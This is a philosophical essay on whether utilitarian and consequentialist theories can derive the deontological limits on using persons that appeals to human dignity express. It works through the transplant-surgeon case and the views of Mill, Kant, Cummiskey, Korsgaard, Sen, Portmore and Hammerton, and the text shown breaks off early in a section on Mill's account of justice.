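# Human Dignity, Utilitarianism and Deontology: Where Limits on the Use of Persons Come From

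## What human dignity means and where the two sides disagree

Human dignity is the unearned worth or status that, on a view now common in ethics and law, all persons share equally and others must respect. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) refers to it in the first sentence of its preamble. People appeal to dignity to condemn torture and slavery, and to explain the conviction that nobody may use a person for the benefit of others without that person's agreement, even when the others would gain a great deal. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, think they can justify this limit by its effects. Deontologists think the limit holds whatever its effects, and that the utilitarian justification misses what is wrong with using people.

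Philosophers often test the disagreement with the case of a transplant surgeon. Philippa Foot raised the problem, and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave it its best-known form in *The Trolley Problem*. Five patients will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man who comes in for his yearly check-up has organs that would save all five. The surgeon asks whether he would give them up, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not cut him up anyway, although operating would save a net four lives. The same people agreed that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five workmen and onto one, so their objection cannot be that it is always wrong to cause one death to prevent five.

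### Four meanings of one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* separates four broad meanings. A defendant who stays composed while a crowd jeers has dignity of bearing. A clerk who resigns rather than falsify the accounts has dignity in the sense of integrity, or living up to a standard. An ambassador has the dignity of rank. Lennart Nordenfelt's *Is Dignity Still Necessary in Health Care?* calls this the dignity of merit, and notes that it comes in degrees and that people can lose it. The fourth meaning, human dignity, is the equal worth or status that nobody has to earn.

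Only the equal status matters to the surgeon's dilemma. Even if the young man has little bearing or integrity and no rank, the surgeon still may not cut him up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four features that lawyers commonly attach to human dignity in international law: every human has it, nobody can lose it, it requires no performance, and it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations. A utilitarian can accept much of this, since she too counts everyone equally whatever their merits, but she starts to disagree at the claim that dignity takes priority.

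Even within this one meaning, philosophers disagree about how much it covers. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, starts from ordinary wrongs. If someone steals Sheila's bicycle while she is at work, the thief wrongs her, but few people would call the theft an attack on her human dignity. If Sheila is disabled, the bicycle is her only means of getting about alone, and the thief takes it to strand her, the description begins to fit. Similarly, shooting a kneeling man in the head seems a far plainer offence against dignity than a panicked robber's shot to the chest, though both kill. Etinson concludes that dignity concerns humiliation and degradation. He objects to theories that equate it with inviolability, because all these acts break rights that such theories treat as inviolable, though only some seem to attack dignity.

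Etinson's cases show that the everyday word "dignity" is narrower than many theories assume, but they do less to settle what the surgeon may do. A surgeon who operates in secret and with real regret intends no insult, so on Etinson's account the main wrong might not be a violation of dignity. Still, it is hard to cut up a man who has refused without expressing some contempt for him. The two sides dispute whether the young man has a status that forbids the operation, and that question remains whatever the status is called.

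### Where the idea came from

Short histories of dignity, such as the one in *A taxonomy of dignity*, typically trace it first to humans being made in God's image, then to social rank, and then, with Immanuel Kant, to rational agency. The part about Kant is accurate. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by something equivalent, from things that have dignity, which have no equivalent. He based dignity on the capacity of rational beings to govern themselves by moral law, and he held that nobody may treat such beings merely as means.

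According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dignity, neither the English word nor its Latin and French counterparts had any settled use for the unearned worth of all persons until about 1830–1850. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 gave "rank of elevation" as a definition. The American Declaration of Independence does not mention human dignity, and the French declaration of 1789 uses the word "dignity" once, for the privileges of public office. The French decree that abolished slavery in 1848 called it an assault on human dignity. Human dignity appeared in constitutions later, possibly starting with Mexico's in 1917 and Germany's Weimar constitution in 1919.

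The older candidates don't hold up well either. Cicero wrote of the dignity of the human race, but he meant that creatures capable of study and reflection should not live for sensual pleasure as cattle do. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that this sets a standard for people to live up to but gives nobody a claim against anyone else. Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) acquired its title after his time, and Brian Copenhaver found the word *dignitas* in it only twice, neither time referring to something humans already possess. Medieval Christian scholars wrote a great deal about dignity and the image of God, but Bonnie Kent found that they did not combine the two into a doctrine of equal human worth.

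Darwall himself traces the link between dignity and rights to Samuel Pufendorf, a natural lawyer who wrote a century before Kant. Pufendorf noticed that anyone who addresses a demand to another person already treats that person as someone who can answer for what he does and make demands in return. This is why someone might answer an insult by saying that he is a man and no dog. Oliver Sensen goes further and argues that Kant never based the duty of respect on an inner value of persons. If Sensen is right, some of the view attributed to Kant comes from his later readers, though that would not weaken the arguments for it.

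Modern law's idea of dignity has sources besides Kant. The German Basic Law opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, and Michael Rosen traces that clause to Roman Catholic thought as well as to Kant, according to Darwall's review of Rosen's history of the concept (*Dignity*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

### The work that dignity does

Legal texts mostly treat dignity as the foundation of rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) states that its rights derive from the inherent dignity of the human person. Drafters tend to assert this link without arguing for it, and philosophers have understood it in at least two ways. Some treat dignity as the premise from which particular rights follow. Others follow Joel Feinberg, who suggested that human dignity may simply be the recognisable capacity to assert claims.

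Feinberg imagined a place called Nowheresville, whose citizens recognise moral duties but have no idea that anyone can claim the performance of a duty as a right. The surgeon may well have a duty not to operate there, much as a driver has a duty to keep to the speed limit, but the young man cannot demand that the surgeon leave him alone and has no standing to hold the surgeon to account afterwards. His consent would have no special power either, whereas in ordinary morality a donor's consent can make permissible an operation that would otherwise be an assault.

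Some defenders of dignity deny that rights are derived from it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks dignity is a high status that people have, and that rights spell out what this status involves. Laura Valentini objects that the notion of inherent dignity is too opaque to explain any right.

*Love and the Basis of Dignity* (Jordan Walters, 2026) adopts a useful checklist from Ariel Zylberman. A satisfactory account of dignity has to explain why all human beings have the same dignity (scope), why people owe respect to the person who has it (direction), and why the duty resists trade-offs (grip). In the surgeon case, scope means that the young man has dignity whoever he is, direction means that the surgeon would wrong *him* and not merely do something wrong, and grip means that saving five other lives doesn't automatically justify the surgeon's act. Walters points out that equal worth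 alone doesn't explain why the duty resists trade-offs, because someone who values everyone equally might for that very reason torture one innocent girl to save ten people.

Another question is whether dignity is a status, which calls for respect, or a value, which may call for promotion. A surgeon who thinks of dignity as a value could reason that five living persons together have more of it than one.

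### What dignity rests on

Kant based dignity on autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by reason. In James Griffin's modern version, people have dignity because they can choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life. This explains very well why the surgeon must not ignore the young man's refusal, but it leaves some people out. Infants and people in irreversible comas lack this capacity, and Griffin accepts that they therefore have no human rights.

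Waldron treats dignity as a conferred status. He argues that modern societies took the rank nobles once held and extended it to everyone, largely through law. Don Herzog replies that an aristocrat's privileges consisted partly in not having to answer to inferiors, which is hard to extend to everyone. Walters objects that social practices could have been different, and that people in a society without the practice of granting everyone this status would still have had reason to respect each other. He compares the norms of a practice with the rules of tag, which bind only those who care about playing well. The fact that our practice requires respect seems to be the wrong sort of reason for respecting someone.

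The belief that humans are made in the image of God gives dignity the right scope, since it covers every human being, and gives believers a strong reason to respect it. But it rests on a theological premise that many people reject, which is one reason secular writers have increasingly given up the claim that dignity is inherent. Walters tries to keep the scope without the theology by arguing that being human is enough, because every human being is fit to be loved in a distinctive way and whatever is lovable is valuable. His account covers infants and comatose patients. Its weak point is probably the step from love to value, because a critic can reply that people love their own kind for reasons that are no evidence of worth.

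The choice among these accounts has consequences in court. Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, examines three British cases about infants with devastating brain damage: Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup. Judges authorised doctors to withdraw life support, and held that further treatment would be an affront to the infants' dignity. Ryan observes that if dignity rests on reason or sentience, these infants probably had none to affront. If it rests on belonging to the species or on bonds of love, it is unclear how treatment threatened it. She proposes that treating someone with dignity means giving the morally important facts about that person their due weight in deciding what to do. This definition fits the infants' cases, but it does not by itself settle what the surgeon should do, because Ryan leaves it to a wider moral theory, which could be utilitarian, to determine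 which facts are important.

The surgeon's patient is an adult who understands the request and refuses it, so he has dignity on every one of these accounts, at least in a society that recognises him as an equal. His case is therefore a good test of the disagreement with utilitarians, which we can examine before philosophers agree on a foundation for dignity.

### Utilitarians and deontologists on the surgeon

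Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone equally. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, equated it with pleasure and the absence of pain, while many later writers prefer the satisfaction of desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that the slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is misleading, because a heavy loss to a few people can outweigh small gains to many. In the surgeon's case, however, each of the five stands to lose as much as the young man does, namely his life, which is why a utilitarian takes the argument for operating seriously.

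Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, the view that rightness depends only on how good the outcomes are, whatever counts as good. Some consequentialists also count knowledge, fairness or respect for rights as goods, so they can reach conclusions about the surgeon that a utilitarian cannot.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their outcomes, even when they would do more good. Such a prohibition is called a constraint. In its usual form, it forbids the surgeon to kill the young man even if doing so would prevent several other killings. Some deontologists think a constraint may be broken when the harm of respecting it is great enough.

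The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes agent-centred from victim-centred reasons for a constraint. On the agent-centred view, the surgeon must keep his own conduct free of evil. On the victim-centred view, the potential victim has a right that others not use his body, labour or talents without his consent. A dignity-based constraint is victim-centred. A deontologist can therefore forbid the operation without mentioning dignity, and the objection that the agent-centred view is morally self-absorbed does not obviously apply to a defender of the young man's dignity.

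### Three things that "derive" can mean

A utilitarian who claims that she can derive the limits people associate with dignity may mean one of three things. She may mean *agreement in practice*, that utilitarians have good reason to adopt the same rules for the world as it is. She may mean *agreement in every case*, that her theory yields the same verdicts in all possible circumstances, however bizarre. Or she may mean *agreement in reason*, that her theory gives the same explanation of why an act is wrong. Much of the argument on this subject goes wrong because a defender establishes one of these claims and a critic attacks another.

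In a real hospital, the two sides seem able to agree in practice. Transplants require a whole team, so the secret would probably come out. Frightened people would then avoid check-ups, and some would die of illnesses that doctors could have caught. The surgeon might also be wrong about the match. Most utilitarians have also never proposed that people calculate before each act. They hold that total welfare determines which acts are right, but leave open which ways of making decisions best promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but a golfer need not calculate forces while planning a shot. A utilitarian can therefore want surgeons to follow a flat rule against operating without consent, and to find the thought of an exception repellent.

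It is much harder for the two sides to agree in every case. If the surgeon is nearly certain that all the transplants will succeed and that the source of the organs will stay secret, the bad consequences that supported the rule disappear, leaving only one life to weigh against five. Utilitarianism then implies that the surgeon ought to operate. Some utilitarians accept this, and add that intuitions shaped by normal situations are a poor guide to such an abnormal one.

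Others revise the theory of what is good. They might count a killing as worse than five deaths from disease, which forbids the operation unless the five are dying because murderers attacked them. In that case, operating also reduces the number of killings. A further revision makes value relative to the agent, so that the surgeon may rate a world containing a killing *by him* as worse than an onlooker would. This forbids the operation, but it abandons a premise that classic utilitarians all accepted, that an outcome has the same value from every point of view, so the prohibition is no longer derived from utilitarian premises. Some philosophers also argue that any plausible moral theory can take consequentialist form if one adjusts the account of value enough. If they are right, the match in verdicts comes from the adjustment, and the prohibition may hardly count as derived at all.

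The two sides can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on the people it disappoints, and gives no separate weight to the fact that someone gave his word. The same reasoning applies to the surgeon in an ordinary hospital, where secrets leak. The utilitarian counts the young man's death, but the five deaths that operating would prevent outweigh it. The case against operating therefore depends on the harm to other patients, who would lose their trust in doctors. A deontologist thinks this explanation is backwards, because the surgeon owes it to the young man not to kill him, and the young man is the one with standing to complain. Walters's remark about the wrong sort of reason was aimed at social practices, but it seems to apply here with at least as much force.

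A utilitarian can agree that the surgeon should think only of the young man's refusal, and that a surgeon who held back merely for fear of scandal would be a bad one. Her theory explains why it is good that people think this way, just as physics explains the golfer's shot even though he isn't thinking about physics. She can also ask the deontologist for an explanation, since the five have lives to lose as well and "he refused" does not obviously settle why their deaths matter less. Thomson took that demand seriously. She noticed how neatly Kant's formula fits the surgeon, who literally uses the young man's body, but she thought there was no obvious answer to what exactly it is to use a person or why exactly it is wrong.

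## Dignity as a good to be promoted

Comparing five lives with one in the surgeon's dilemma leaves out dignity. A consequentialist might therefore count dignity among the goods that make an outcome better. An outcome in which the surgeon cuts up a man who refused would then be worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, and someone who aims at the best outcome may have a reason to leave him alone.

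Consequentialists who treat dignity as a good to be promoted have understood that good in different ways. Mill counted a sense of dignity as part of happiness, while others have sought to promote the rational capacities of persons or respect for rights. As the good shifts from happiness to rational capacities to respect for rights, the verdicts come closer to those of an ordinary constraint on the use of persons, but welfare explains less of them.

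### Mill's sense of dignity

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill answered critics who had called the pursuit of pleasure a doctrine fit only for swine. He replied that the critics were the ones degrading human beings, since they assumed that people can enjoy nothing a pig cannot. He thought pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and that the people to judge between two pleasures are those who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, that pleasure is the more valuable. If they would choose it even if it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides.

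Mill thought it obvious that hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in return for a full allowance of animal pleasures, and that no intelligent person would become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is better satisfied. He considered pride and the love of liberty as explanations for this unwillingness, but settled on "a sense of dignity". He wrote that all human beings have it in some form, and that it is so essential to the happiness of those who have it strongly that they cannot want anything that conflicts with it for more than a moment.

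Mill did not spell out why the sense of dignity matters so much, but Fox reconstructs an answer in *Two Pessimisms in Mill*. Mill identified a thing's nature with what it can do and undergo, so on his view the dignity of human nature lies in what people could become, and in particular in their capacity for a noble life. By "noble" he meant something close to "beautiful" as applied to conduct. Fox compares a person to a slab of marble that could become a unique masterpiece. The comparison understates the case for people, because a sculptor could have used another slab, but no one else can live this person's life. The sense of dignity is then a form of self-respect, the awareness of having this capacity, and someone in wretched circumstances can keep it even when she has no chance to act on it. On this reading, when Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied,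 he meant that Socrates is dissatisfied because he knows he is capable of more.

This does give a utilitarian an argument that Bentham lacked. Suppose a crowd enjoys watching guards strip and mock a prisoner. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a large enough crowd will outweigh the prisoner's misery, but no crowd can do so if self-respect ranks above any quantity of that kind of amusement. Mill's test covers only trades within a single life, so a utilitarian needs another premise to get from "she would not swap her self-respect for lower pleasures" to "nobody may take it from her to provide lower pleasures for others". But a utilitarian already accepts that premise, because she adds up welfare across people on the same scale she uses within a life.

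Counting dignity as a good to be promoted doesn't protect the surgeon's patient. The five people who need organs would also lose their self-respect and higher pleasures by dying, so giving these goods more weight leaves the ratio at five to one.

Mill's sense of dignity differs from the equal status that lawyers and deontologists mean by human dignity. He said it varies "in some, though by no means in exact, proportion" to a person's higher faculties, so some people have more of it than others. Fox's reading narrows the difference, since Mill thought everyone could develop the relevant sensibilities, but a capacity that people happen to share is still not a status that others must respect.

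### Humiliation, felt and unfelt

A utilitarian can also look at how dignity is injured. A torturer inflicts pain and also makes his victim feel worthless, a feeling that can outlast the wounds by decades. If she counts humiliation as a serious harm in its own right, the utilitarian can explain why stealing a bicycle is worse when the theft strands a disabled woman. She can also explain less obvious injuries. Fox mentions Moshe Halbertal's observation that refusing someone's gift can deny her dignity, because it suggests that she has nothing worth giving.

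The hard case is a victim who never finds out, such as an anaesthetised woman whose doctor lets students practise an intimate examination on her without her consent. She feels no humiliation, and if welfare consists of experiences, her life goes exactly as well as it would have otherwise. The students learn something that will benefit their future patients. The only remaining objection is the risk that someone will talk, but most people would think the examination wrong even if nobody ever did.

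A utilitarian can adopt a different account of welfare, such as the view that a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied. On that view the woman has lost something, because people treated her in a way she did not want. It seems right to call that a harm. But the students and their future patients have desires too, and the theory does not guarantee that hers will outweigh theirs.

Avishai Margalit's *The Decent Society* (1996) instead defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured, whether or not she feels injured. By this definition, the unconscious woman is humiliated. Her sound reason is presumably that the doctor used her body as teaching material without the permission he needed. If so, the harm depends on a prior judgment that he wronged her, and a utilitarian who uses the harm to explain the wrong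 is arguing in a circle. The utilitarian can still count the harm among the bad effects, but only by relying on that prior judgment.

Some victims know what others do to them and yet feel no humiliation. A servant who has learned from childhood to think little of herself may take a slap as a matter of course, while a vain aristocrat may feel deeply ashamed because a shopkeeper failed to bow. If felt humiliation is the measure of harm, the aristocrat suffers more, and oppression does less harm the more fully its victims accept it. Mill has a good answer to this problem. He distinguished happiness from contentment, so he could say that the servant is content but that anyone who had known both conditions would refuse to change places with her. This answer fails for the woman on the operating table, whose self-respect is intact and who would pass any test of happiness Mill might set.

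### Promoting rational nature

The American philosopher David Cummiskey starts from Kant instead of taking pleasure as the fundamental measure. Most readers think Kant refuted consequentialism by arguing that an act's moral worth depends on the principle the agent acts on, not the result she expects. In *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law*, Cummiskey (1989) replies that this argument is about motives and leaves open what duty requires people to do.

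Cummiskey's best evidence is Kant's own example of two helpers. A sympathetic man helps others because he enjoys spreading happiness, and a dutiful man with no such inclination helps them because it is his duty. Kant held that only the dutiful man's act has moral worth. But both men aim to make others better off, so that aim can't be the reason the sympathetic man's act lacks moral worth. A person could therefore promote the general good out of duty, without any inclination to do so and even at great sacrifice, and Kant's argument would not apply to her. Cummiskey thinks Kant overlooked this possibility because his real opponent was a sophisticated egoist. Kant assumed that anyone who adopts a goal for reasons other than duty must be after the pleasure it will bring, which is not true of a dutiful consequentialist.

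If Kant's account of motivation doesn't produce constraints, they have to come from somewhere else in his theory. Kant distinguished perfect duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, from imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave some latitude about when and how much to help. If perfect duties always limit imperfect ones, the surgeon may not kill to help others. Cummiskey objects that Kantians assume this priority when they need to prove it.

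Cummiskey makes the positive case for promoting dignity in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), borrowing the outline of an argument from Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant. The argument is that when I choose a goal, I treat it as worth pursuing. Its worth depends on a rational being having chosen it, so I must regard the capacity to choose goals as valuable. Everyone else can reason the same way about their own capacity, so rational nature has this value wherever it occurs. Many Kantians would agree up to this point, but Cummiskey concludes that we should protect and foster what has this value as effectively as possible. In *Dignity, Contractualism and Consequentialism* (2008), he says that people respect the dignity of persons by promoting the flourishing of rational nature. He contrasts this with contractualist theories, which explain respect by what people could agree to,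 and with theories on which dignity is a special value that directly justifies constraints.

Cummiskey's theory protects people better than one based on pleasure does. According to the synopsis on the bookseller Powell's site, the capacity for rational action comes before happiness, so no quantity of entertainment could justify killing someone or drugging her into cheerful stupor. However, the theory does count numbers when rational beings are at stake on both sides. In a passage quoted by Weinstock (2000), in *David Cummiskey, Kantian Consequentialism*, Cummiskey asks how a concern for rational beings could lead anyone to refuse to sacrifice some of them when this would prevent greater losses among them. He accepts that in exceptional circumstances there may be an obligation to sacrifice innocent people, perhaps including oneself.

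Cummiskey takes dignity seriously and still reaches nearly the same verdict as the utilitarian on the perfectly secret operation. If he is right, a deontologist can't defend the young man by appealing to his dignity alone, because the five have dignity too.

Korsgaard answers that an action is an act done for a purpose, and that we should assess the act and purpose together, in this case *cutting up an unwilling man in order to save five*. If that whole cannot express a good reason, it is wrong, and the deontologist has no forgone benefit to explain away. She rejects the view that the function of an action is to produce something, though she grants that on that view it is natural to judge actions by their results, and anyone who believes in constraints then has to explain them.

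Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, accepts most of this for the sake of argument but denies that it excludes his view. He grants that moral principles must come from correct deliberation, not from a goal fixed in advance. But Kant thought that such deliberation yields goals everyone must have, including the happiness of others, and nothing so far shows that people need not pursue these goals as effectively as possible. Kant's test of universal law doesn't exclude the view either. On Korsgaard's reading, a principle fails the test if everyone acting on it would defeat its purpose, and if everyone tried to promote the good, there would presumably be more of it.

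Cummiskey describes the resulting question as open, which seems right. His replies show that a consequentialist principle might pass Kant's tests, but not that Kant's premises lead to one. Korsgaard still has to explain why saving five could not be a good enough reason for the operation.

### Values that call for respect

A Kantian can also challenge the step from "rational nature is valuable" to "rational nature should be promoted". Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, argues that Cummiskey relies on an idea of value that Kant did not hold. Cummiskey first identifies a valuable thing and then asks what people should do about it. For Kant, according to Dean, a thing has value because a rational agent would choose it, so we cannot identify what is valuable before settling what rational agents would choose. On this reading, starting with a stock of value to be increased already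 assumes the consequentialist's conclusion.

To promote a value is to try to bring about more of it, while to respect a value is to let it govern how one treats the things that have it. This distinction applies well beyond Kant. T. M. Scanlon's example is friendship. If a man betrays his friend in order to make several new ones, he doesn't show that he values friendship highly. He may have more friends, but he has misunderstood what is good about friendship. Joshua Glasgow applies the distinction to persons. *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity* describes his reading of Kant, on which good things are things we want to preserve, promote or bring about, but humanity is an "independently existing end" whose demands we already face. *Rethinking the Value of Humanity* goes further in a passage on David Velleman's view, which describes a kind of value that people appreciate properly only when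 they refuse to compare its bearer with anything else.

Weinstock argues that an obligation to sacrifice one rational being to save two makes sense only if it doesn't matter which individuals exist, so long as there are as many as possible. But then it should be just as good to sacrifice one person so that two new people come into existence, which almost nobody believes. Cummiskey avoids this conclusion by counting only benefits to people who exist anyway, a restriction Weinstock finds ad hoc. That objection is probably too quick, because a consequentialist who cares about losses has a fairly natural reason to treat the two cases differently, since people who were never conceived have no lives to lose.

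The distinction between promoting and respecting does establish that dignity is not *only* something to promote. The surgeon who reasons that five living persons contain more dignity than one makes much the same kind of mistake as the man who betrays his friend. Yet this doesn't show that the surgeon must let the five die. They are also irreplaceable, and a surgeon who refuses to compare persons has no reason to favour the young man over any of them. Kant accepted a duty to help others where one can, and Dean notes that Onora O'Neill, who is no consequentialist, argues for a duty to provide people with the conditions of rational agency. Kantians who recognise demands both to respect persons and to help them need an argument that respect comes first, because the claim that persons are ends and not products does not establish this on its own.

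In a footnote, Dean also wonders whether Cummiskey's theory is consequentialist at all. It requires people to maximise the conditions of rational agency and to ensure that these conditions are equal for everyone, and it allows duties to oneself to differ from duties to others. Few consequentialist theories have these features.

The Slovak philosopher Vasil Gluchman defends a form of consequentialism without trying to derive it from Kant. In *Human Dignity and Non-Utilitarian Consequentialist "Ethics of Social Consequences"* (2007), he gives dignity an important place among the values that bear on right action, and he believes his theory provides what critics have found missing in utilitarianism. It effectively answers the charge that consequentialists care only about pleasure. But adding dignity to the list of goods doesn't settle what to do when protecting the dignity of five people requires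 attacking the dignity of one, and this problem will remain as long as the theory ranks outcomes impartially.

### The utilitarianism of rights

The problem may be treating dignity as a quantity that persons contain. A consequentialist could instead look at how people treat each other, and count rights violations as bad in themselves, in addition to the suffering they cause. Other things being equal, the best outcome would then be the one with the fewest violations, with graver ones given more weight.

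The American philosopher Robert Nozick coined the name "utilitarianism of rights" for a view he rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he made respect for individual rights the key standard for judging what states do. The view is better than its origin suggests. It implies that killing the young man is wrong when the five are merely ill, as does the theory that counts a killing as worse than five deaths from disease. It also implies that examining the unconscious woman is wrong, because the students violate her right over her own body even if she never finds out.

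But it fails the young man in the same circumstances. If five murderers have each poisoned one of the patients, refraining leads to five violations of the right to life and operating to only one, so the surgeon must operate *for the sake of the right to life*. This hardly seems to respect the young man's own right. He wanted nobody to take his organs without his agreement, and the surgeon has merely counted the violation of his right towards a total to be reduced.

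Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, proposed a more flexible version in his article "Rights and Agency" (1982). In his "goal rights system", the fulfilment and violation of rights are among the things that make a state of affairs better or worse, and one chooses actions partly by their effects on that state. He illustrated it with a shopkeeper, Ali, whom a racist gang plans to beat up. Ali's friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into a third person's room to find out where Ali will be. If only pleasure and suffering counted, a large enough gang might enjoy the beating more than Ali suffered from it, and Donna would have no reason to interfere. If rights were strict limits on what each person may do, she would have to respect the third person's privacy and let the gang beat Ali. Sen thought both results absurd. In his view, Ali's right not to be beaten gives Donna a reason to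 act that outweighs the reason against a minor break-in.

The example is persuasive, and it exposes a weakness in any theory of rights that consists only of prohibitions. Rights seem to be things worth protecting as well as limits to observe. But Donna's violation is minor, since she only opens a door, whereas the surgeon kills a man. One can accept that people may commit a minor violation to prevent a grave one and still deny that they may commit one grave violation to prevent five equally grave ones.

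### A separate ranking for each agent

A consequentialist might wonder whether a more sophisticated ranking of outcomes would forbid the operation even when murderers poisoned the five. Philosophers call the strategy of adjusting the account of value until it gives the desired verdicts *consequentialising*. Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory* quotes Campbell Brown on how frustrating it is to argue with someone who uses it.

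So long as everyone shares a single ranking, a constraint resists the strategy. Nair's example is Mary, who can murder one innocent person. If she doesn't, Sally and Tim will each murder a different one. A constraint forbids Mary to do it, so a consequentialist who wants to agree must rank the outcome in which Sally and Tim are murderers above the outcome in which only Mary is. But the constraint binds Sally as well. In a matching case, where Sally could murder one person to stop Mary and Tim, the outcome with Mary and Tim as murderers must rank above the outcome with only Sally. Suppose also that an extra murder always makes an outcome worse. Then, writing S for the outcome in which only Sally murders, and so on:

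- S is better than S+T, and S+T is better than M.
- M is better than M+T, and M+T is better than S.

It follows that S is better than M and M is better than S, which is impossible.

The argument depends on what one assumes about value, and Nair insists that philosophers were mistaken to think they could draw this line without such assumptions. One response is that a murder committed *in order to prevent murders* is worse than an ordinary one, so Mary's killing in the first case is a different event from her killing in the second. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, finds it deeply implausible that anyone should have such a goal.

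The more popular solution, which Nair traces to Sen's article, is to make value relative to the agent. Mary's ranking puts the outcome in which she murders below the one in which Sally and Tim do, but Sally's ranking need not. The contradiction disappears because "better" now means "better from Mary's position" or "better from Sally's". Philosophers call the resulting reasons agent-relative because they refer back to the person who acts, whereas a reason to reduce murders in general is agent-neutral because everyone shares it.

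Portmore defends a theory of this kind, on which an act is permissible if and only if the agent has no available alternative whose prospect they ought to prefer. He argues that it explains constraints better than rules that simply forbid certain acts. Everyone agrees that people should have certain goals and should, other things being equal, do what best achieves them. If the surgeon ought to have the goal of not killing people himself, those two claims already explain why he may not operate, without a further prohibition. The theory also accounts for exceptions. People should keep a promise to help a friend move even if breaking it would lead two others to keep comparable promises, but they may break it to save someone from losing a limb, or to stop a thousand other people from breaking theirs.

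The theory has a problem when the other violations are the agent's own. Suppose that the surgeon poisoned the five patients himself yesterday. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people, and if he cuts up the young man to save them, he will have killed one. A surgeon whose goal is to minimise his own killings has to operate. Most people would think the young man's position had not changed, since his objection to being cut up for parts does not depend on who made the others ill.

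Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, argues instead that constraints require agents to minimise their own violations. Suppose Sylvia has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César, and can now keep either her promises to Asha and Beth or her promise to César. Under the rule "do not break promises", she does wrong either way and gets no guidance. Under a rule to minimise her own promise-breaking, she should let César down, which is the sensible choice. Hammerton extends this reasoning to every constraint and concludes that consequentialism is in a strong position to explain them.

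His example is convincing about promises, but Sylvia will break a promise whatever she does, whereas the surgeon who poisoned his patients can still avoid killing anyone today. Hammerton considers a rule that would reflect this difference by requiring each agent to minimise violations at the present moment. That rule forbids the operation in every version of the story, as the table shows.

| What the surgeon aims at | The five have a disease | Murderers poisoned the five | The surgeon poisoned the five |
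|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | Operate (1 against 5) | Operate (1 against 5) | Operate (1 against 5) |
| Fewest killings by anyone | Refrain (0 against 1) | Operate (1 against 5) | Operate (1 against 5) |
| Fewest killings by himself | Refrain (0 against 1) | Refrain (0 against 1) | Operate (1 against 5) |
| Fewest killings by himself now | Refrain (0 against 1) | Refrain (0 against 1) | Refrain (0 against 1) |

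The goal in the bottom row matches an ordinary constraint on killing in all three cases, but nobody would have thought of it without trying to match that constraint. It is easy to see why someone should want fewer killings, and even why he should especially want not to be a killer. It is much harder to see why he should mind killing one person this afternoon more than having killed five by this evening, unless the reason is that the young man has a claim on him now.

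Whether this derives a constraint or merely restates it depends on which comes first, the goal of not killing or the wrongness of killing. Portmore says the surgeon must not kill because he ought to have the goal of not killing. A defender of side constraints, Nozick's term for limits on what one may do in pursuit of any goal, says the surgeon ought to have the goal because killing is wrong. Portmore's order is coherent, and one can prefer it for its simplicity, but one can still ask why the surgeon ought to have that goal. Portmore's own answer begins from a Kantian theory of value. He classifies his theory as both consequentialist and deontological because its constraints rest on a duty to respect people and their capacity to set their own ends. A deontologist could accept nearly all of that answer, though not the consequentialist label.

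Agent-relative rankings are also hard to reconcile with the victim-centred view of constraints that Frances Kamm defends. Nair replies that if Kamm is right, what each agent ought to prefer will reflect that. No doubt it will, but then the young man's status shapes the ranking, and the ranking adds nothing to the explanation of why he may not be killed.

None of this makes agent-relative theories false, and they may be the best account of common moral opinion. But, as Emet points out in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, they give up the impartiality that draws many people to consequentialism. Mill, by contrast, kept the impartial standard in explaining rights and justice, and argued that society does best by protecting certain interests with especially firm rules.

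## Constraints as rules that produce the most welfare

A utilitarian can defend the surgeon's patient by arguing that people live better in a society whose surgeons never operate on anyone who refuses than in one whose surgeons make exceptions, and that surgeons should therefore treat a refusal as final. On this view the constraint is a rule, and its effect on everyone's welfare justifies it. She does not need to count dignity as an extra good or give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. This is the strongest derivation available to utilitarians because it assumes only that welfare matters and that people behave roughly as they do.

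### Mill on rights and security

Mill set out the argument in *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility*, the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He regarded justice as one of the strongest obstacles to his theory, since people feel that its demands are absolute and quite unlike those of expediency. To find out what this feeling responds to, he went through the things people call unjust, such as depriving someone of a legal or moral right, treating people worse than they deserve, and breaking faith. Each case involves a wrong and a particular person who suffers it. Generosity is different, because people ought to be generous but nobody in particular can demand their generosity as a right.

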